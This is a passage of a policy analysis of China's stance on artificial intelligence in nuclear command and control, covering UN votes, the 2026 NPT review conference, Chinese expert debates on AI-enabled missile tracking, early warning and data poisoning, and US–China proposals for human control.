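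China also abstained on two paragraphs of that other draft, yet voted for it as a whole. It could have done the same with L.56, and the fact that it didn't suggests that it objected to more than the two paragraphs. The second objection, about sensitive systems, would explain this, because the entire resolution is about nuclear command. Still, China deliberately chose a milder vote on L.56 than the no votes it cast elsewhere. That same afternoon, it voted against a draft on banning nuclear weapons outright. It also voted against two preambular paragraphs of Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

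China's delegate did not repeat the Lima principle, which the Assembly's draft quoted approvingly. Repeating it would have done China no harm and would have shown that its abstention was not a retreat from the principle. The delegate may have thought this unnecessary because the principle was already in the text. "Controllable" weapons and "people-centered" AI express similar ideas, but neither phrase assigns the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans.

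### Did China's reasons resemble the Western ones?

In a joint explanation at the same meeting, France, Britain and the United States said they could not support L.56 because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also restated their 2022 commitment on human control. This was nine months into Donald Trump's second term, so the US commitment had already continued under the new administration before the United States repeated it in its 2026 national report.

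In effect, the Western complaint and China's first objection were both that the draft was too negative about AI, and this criticism has some merit. The only benefits the Assembly mentioned were for disarmament, such as better verification. It did not mention that governments might use AI to catch errors in warning data or protect their networks from intruders.

Unlike the three Western governments, China objected to L.56 on the ground that nuclear command is too sensitive for the Assembly to discuss. This was closer to Pakistan's complaint that the draft overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states share sensitive information about NC3. But Pakistan disagreed with China about the risks. It thought the draft was too narrow because AI-enabled decision support and fully autonomous systems can cause escalation even outside nuclear command, and it voted for both of the paragraphs on which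 China abstained. Pakistan also said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Given these explanations, the vote is a poor guide to how much human control each government accepts. The three governments with the broadest promise voted against the resolution. China, with a narrower promise, abstained, as did Pakistan, which had just explicitly endorsed human decision-making. China's abstention is therefore weak evidence that it wants machines to make nuclear decisions, and better evidence that it does not want the Assembly to set rules for its command system. One would also expect that reluctance from a government that had accepted the Lima wording but not the trilateral one.

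China's argument about sensitivity is less convincing against the request to publish policies, because China considers openness about policies the most useful kind. The Assembly also left each state free to withhold anything that would harm its security. China could have answered with one sentence extending the Lima principle to its command system, but the white paper it issued in November 2025, between the two votes, contains no such sentence. The word "operationalizing" may have been the obstacle, because a government cannot explain how it keeps people in control without describing some of the system.

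### The 2026 review conference and the next UN session

The NPT Review Conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 was the first large meeting of treaty parties after the Assembly's request for common understandings. It ended without agreement on a substantive final document, as the two previous review conferences had, and the next is due in 2031. The parties therefore adopted no common language on AI in nuclear command that could reconcile China's position with the Western one. National statements had not narrowed the gap either, since the United States repeated its broad promise and Sun did not mention AI in his speech.

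On 27 October 2026, the UN First Committee approved Japan's annual disarmament resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China voted against it. In *日本の核廃絶決議案、国連第一委で150か国の賛成で採択 中ロなど7か国が反対*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) listed the other opponents as Burundi, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and South Africa. One paragraph of the resolution recommends discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies as a way to reduce nuclear risk.

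Besides that paragraph, the resolution expresses concern about the rapid and opaque expansion of some nuclear arsenals and asks nuclear-weapon states to report data on their forces in a common format. China has long objected to such demands, and 春夏冬 noted that it had also opposed Japan's resolution in 2020 and 2021. Its vote therefore does not show that it rejected the paragraph.

Another paragraph calls on the nuclear-weapon states to pursue measures that include a multilateral dialogue on strategic stability. Fu had asked for something similar in January 2022. By April 2026 Sun, who holds Fu's old post, had "no interest" in the multilateral dialogue another country was proposing. The two positions are compatible if China's main concern is who sets the agenda. Fu wanted talks that would include American missile defence and space systems, whereas the resolution China opposed in October focused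 on the size and secrecy of nuclear arsenals.

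## What Chinese experts argue

Chinese officials have explained little of their thinking on AI in nuclear command. Chinese scholars and military writers have published much more, and they worry about American technology at least as much as about machines making decisions.

### Who the experts are

The writers closest to the nuclear forces work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. They include researchers at its National University of Defense Technology and contributors to its official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*. Zhang Gaosheng works at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank. University scholars such as Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua are further from the government, but both take part in unofficial (Track II) talks with American experts.

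Writers outside China also follow the debate. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), by Fei Su of SIPRI and Jingdong Yuan of the University of Sydney, provides an annotated bibliography of Chinese-language writing. In 2025 Alex Lewis Richter reviewed the Chinese arguments for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. English readers depend heavily on such reviews, which sometimes name a journal but not the author.

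This literature shows which dangers and uses Chinese specialists take seriously and what editors in China will print, but not what the Central Military Commission has decided. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) found plenty of Chinese analysis of American and Russian nuclear AI but no detailed public discussion of China's own. Some of the Chinese literature also draws on Western work. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts who were following a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, so a warning that appears in both Chinese and Western work may have a single origin.

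The experts may still influence policy. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, credits five years of Track II talks between Brookings and Tsinghua with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement. Brookings is describing talks it helped organise, but the timing fits, since they began in 2019.

### Could AI find China's missiles?

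China can retaliate only if enough of its missiles survive an attack. Many Chinese writers fear that AI will make those missiles easier to find. Satellites, drones and undersea sensors collect more data than human analysts can search. AI software could pick out a mobile launcher in an image, recognise it in later images and predict where it is going. Commanders could then strike it with a conventional or nuclear missile before it moved again. Any missiles China still managed to launch would face American missile defences, which AI would also strengthen by improving early warning.

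Yuan sets out both the search and defence parts of this argument, and cites a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Tianjiao Jiang on American military AI and strategic stability. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua had already raised this worry in August 2018, when they wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared tracking technology that would, once mature, "threaten their retaliatory capabilities". Su, Wan and colleagues translate the passage in a 2025 SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

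Some invented numbers show why the combination matters. Suppose that China has 100 mobile missiles, that a first strike destroys 80 per cent of them and that defences stop half of the rest. The number that get through is

100 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10.

If AI raises the share destroyed to 95 per cent and the share intercepted to 70 per cent, the number becomes

100 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5.

Neither improvement sounds dramatic, but together they remove 85 per cent of the retaliation.

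Some Chinese analysts have warned of attacks that might not require nuclear weapons. A *PLA Daily* article of 20 July 2021, apparently by Xu Lin and two co-authors, warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and strike first, giving one side "unilaterally assured destruction". Three months later, analysts from the National University of Defense Technology argued that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems very quickly. A government that could not tell who was responsible might feel pressed to use its nuclear weapons while they still worked.

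Other Chinese experts doubt that drones could find and destroy nuclear forces. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, a 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* argued that drones with conventional explosives do little damage to reinforced silos and have less range than ballistic missiles. It added that launchers can hide in mountain caves, and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans for submarines.

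This argument is a good answer to drones, but a weaker one to satellites that guide missiles fired from far away. Other Chinese analysts partly dispute it for submarines. They argue that underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages submarines must use and then follow them, which would take far fewer drones than searching an ocean. These analysts see this as an opportunity for China as well as a threat. But China has six Jin-class missile submarines and the United States has 14 Ohio-class ones, so China would lose a larger share of its fleet with each submarine found. Su, Wan and colleagues also point to a 2023 test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI on sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines.

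Yuan found that Chinese experts were generally confident that strategic stability can survive, because nuclear-armed states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. That seems right for now, but Chinese analysts writing in March 2025 expected American AI to push China into making its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences. The United States would then have more to track and more reason to improve its software, so AI could drive an arms race even if it never found a hidden launcher.

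### What AI could do for China's own command system

Chinese writers also see uses for AI at home, mostly in early warning. Commanders in a crisis may receive more information than they can absorb. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts think AI could screen the data, improve its quality and separate false warnings from real ones, which would give leaders more time. A 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence* suggested that software could also propose responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

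One Chinese analysis in Su and Yuan's bibliography lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons. The first is to cross-check intelligence, so that analysts recognise an attack sooner and can predict where an enemy may deploy its weapons. The second is to improve command and control. The third is to build launchers that operate more independently and to strengthen the weapons' "autonomous strike capability". It is unclear from the quoted text whether this phrase means better guidance after launch or much more.

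The case for using AI to protect communications is weaker. Some Chinese writers expect AI to search networks for weaknesses and detect intruders before an attack cuts the links to the missile forces. But writers in the *Journal of Intelligence* also recommended older remedies, such as more backup links and a network layout that is harder for outsiders to map. Backup links help against both bombing and hacking, and using them doesn't require trusting an algorithm.

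How much these uses matter depends on whether China intends to launch before incoming warheads land. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Rocket Force, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons arrived. Yang is well placed to know, but a retired officer's remark does not establish official doctrine. Su, Wan and colleagues, who quote him, add that nobody has yet directly linked AI to China's efforts to respond this quickly.

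### Errors, poisoned data and less time

The same literature lists many ways AI could fail. Machine learning needs examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attacks to learn from. One Chinese observer concluded that models trained on so little data would be unreliable in nuclear systems.

An enemy could also corrupt the data. Zhang Gaosheng warned in April 2025 that AI in NC3 would raise the risk of escalation, and Yuan cites his article in describing how opponents could contaminate training data so that software misclassifies its inputs. According to the *PLA Daily* article, an adversary that knew how a model weighed evidence could mislead it without breaking into it, by showing some things and hiding others. The analysts from the National University of Defense Technology added that a rival's intelligence service might mistake fabricated video or audio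 of political or military leaders (deepfakes) for real recordings.

Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, argued in early 2025 that if nobody can see how a nuclear control system reached its answer, its own users may doubt it in an emergency. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University had argued in 2022 that this opacity would also leave each government unable to predict what the other's AI would do, or why.

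Lu describes officers who trust the machine too little, but Sun Chenghao worries about people trusting it too much. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he wrote that people in many supposedly supervised systems have been reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Both problems can occur in the same command post, where officers may ignore a warning system after a run of false alarms, then follow it without question when they have no time to think.

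Chinese writers say both that AI would give leaders more time and that it would leave them less. Both can be true, because software may save minutes in analysing an attack while cyberattacks at machine speed and a rival's faster targeting take minutes away. A government that planned to ride out an attack could use any time it saved to check the warning, while one that planned to launch first might use it to launch sooner.

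### How far AI should go if a human decides

None of the Chinese experts named here wants AI to decide on nuclear war, but they disagree about AI's role in the steps before that decision, which the Lima statement does not cover.

Sun Chenghao argues that the need for human control depends on a system's function. Nuclear command should keep a human in or on the loop, while some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually run without one, provided that they do not directly trigger lethal consequences. Early-warning satellites are hard to classify under this rule because they are surveillance systems, but their data could start a nuclear war within half an hour. A loose reading could leave this data, the most dangerous input to a nuclear decision, with the least supervision. Sun also sets a stricter requirement that governments be able to demonstrate that human control is real.

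Besides a human in the loop, Jiang recommends safeguards that do not depend on the person in charge, namely nuclear fail-safes and a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned platforms. The proposals for more autonomous launchers, or for software that drafts nuclear options, would evidently give AI a larger role. Yuan wants the strictest limits. He calls for negotiations on binding agreements to stop AI in NC3 from playing "any role in making nuclear use decisions", which on a literal reading would rule out a program that ranks options for a leader.

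Yuan reports that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI and treat human intervention as central. Their position reflects the current state of the technology more than a fixed principle. If reliability is their main objection, better software will weaken it, and the military authors are the most likely to say so first.

### No first use or a pledge on AI?

China's diplomacy implies that a promise of no first use matters more than a promise about AI. China has proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other four nuclear-weapon states but, as far as the public record shows, has asked them only to discuss AI. This ranking reflects the official position more than scholars' views. Jiang's recommendations to Washington and Beijing put human control of nuclear weapons first and nuclear posture fifth.

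The case for a no-first-use policy is reasonable. If leaders believed that no rival would strike first, they would be more sceptical of an alarm and could wait before responding. The policy also addresses deliberate human decisions to start a nuclear war, which a pledge on AI leaves every government free to make.

A government with a no-first-use policy could still retaliate by mistake after a false alarm if it launched on warning. Su, Wan and colleagues suggest that governments might agree that it is dangerous to launch on a warning based on AI-generated inputs, even if they agree on little else.

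Another objection, based on Chinese experts' own fears, is that an American promise of no first use would not stop conventional missiles, drones or cyberattacks from disabling Chinese launchers. Yuan describes how entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases or command links, could make this worse. Commanders might mistake a conventional strike on a shared link for the start of a nuclear attack and feel they had to use their missiles or lose them. China would then have to choose between keeping its no-first-use policy and preserving its deterrent, and neither that policy nor the Lima statement would have prevented the crisis.

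### The proposals from Brookings and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network

Some of the same experts have made proposals to address these worries. In September 2026 the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang each suggested steps for the US and Chinese governments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes these suggestions. Jiang had already written a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* makes eight recommendations in response to China's 2025 white paper.

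The table lists the main items. The possible checks are inferences.

| Proposal | What governments would have to do | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command or vital infrastructure (Sisson, 2026) | Require a person to authorise each attack | Barely, unless the attacker disclosed its own records |
| AI may not decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command by itself (Jiang, 2026) | Adopt both limits and build them into military systems | Read the published rules, but not see the software |
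| A shared definition of "meaningful human control" (Jiang, 2026) | Negotiate one text | Compare each side's policies with it |
| A military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang, 2026) | Staff it and agree on standard messages | Make regular test calls |
| No attacks on AI systems within NC3 (Jiang's brief) | Order cyber forces to leave them alone | Look for intrusions, though the culprit may be unclear |
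| No nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms (Jiang's brief) | Exclude them from forces and procurement plans | Observe or inspect platforms, with difficulty if they also carry conventional weapons |
| Nuclear fail-safes (Jiang's brief) | Review and strengthen their own safeguards | Confirm that a review took place, but not its findings |

Elsewhere in his brief, Jiang says he wants the Chinese and U.S. leaders to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. He also wants a crisis mechanism for accidents involving unmanned equipment and space assets, and continued dialogue on nuclear posture. He suggests that the two countries train other nuclear-armed states to avoid AI-related crises and cooperate on popular culture about the danger.

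The proposed limits on interfering with nuclear command are similar but leave different gaps. Sisson's rule and Jiang's red line, which covers autonomous attacks, would both still allow a cyberattack that a person had ordered. Jiang's earlier brief would protect only the AI within NC3. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, proposed in the same dialogue that neither side use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, but this would still allow hacking without AI. None of the four includes the simplest rule, a ban on all attacks on nuclear command. Militaries may want to keep the option of such attacks in wartime, and spies have reasons to enter the same networks in peacetime.

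Kahl also explained why such rules are hard to verify. Outsiders can rarely tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not, and the openness needed to prove which is which could expose secrets. The victim of a cyberattack may eventually work out where it came from, but not whether an officer or a program ordered it. Sun Chenghao suggested keeping detailed logs of AI errors, which could help investigators afterwards if a government were willing to share them.

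Jiang wants a shared definition so that the two countries do not use the same wording to justify different levels of autonomy. The dialogue has begun to address vocabulary, but *Brookings' Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes two parallel lists, one American and one Chinese.

The hotline is the easiest proposal to check but perhaps the hardest to make useful. It would let one government say that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorised before the other treated it as an attack. But Jiang also worries that automated exchanges could move too fast for people to intervene, and a telephone call is slower still. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. She expects that nobody in the Chinese system would talk until the top leadership had settled on a response, "which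 may take days if not longer". A hotline would need duty officers authorised to send at least a holding message. Given the worry about deepfakes, it would also need a way to prove who was speaking, as Kahl recommends.

Su, Wan and colleagues suggest regulating behaviour that others can see, which would avoid part of the verification problem. Their models are two agreements between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. For example, a rule on how underwater drones behave near crewed submarines would not require anyone to inspect code, but it would not address warning software.

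Neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals by 17 September 2026, according to AsiaOne. That same week Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", which does not suggest much interest in limits. After Xi's visit later that month, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents that resembles Jiang's hotline, but there is no public evidence that his proposal inspired it or that the channel is military. No official reply to his brief appears to be public, and the accounts of the November summit in Shenzhen did not include the reaffirmation he had asked for.

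*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear or AI issues. The centre is starting a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and the other nuclear powers might accept.
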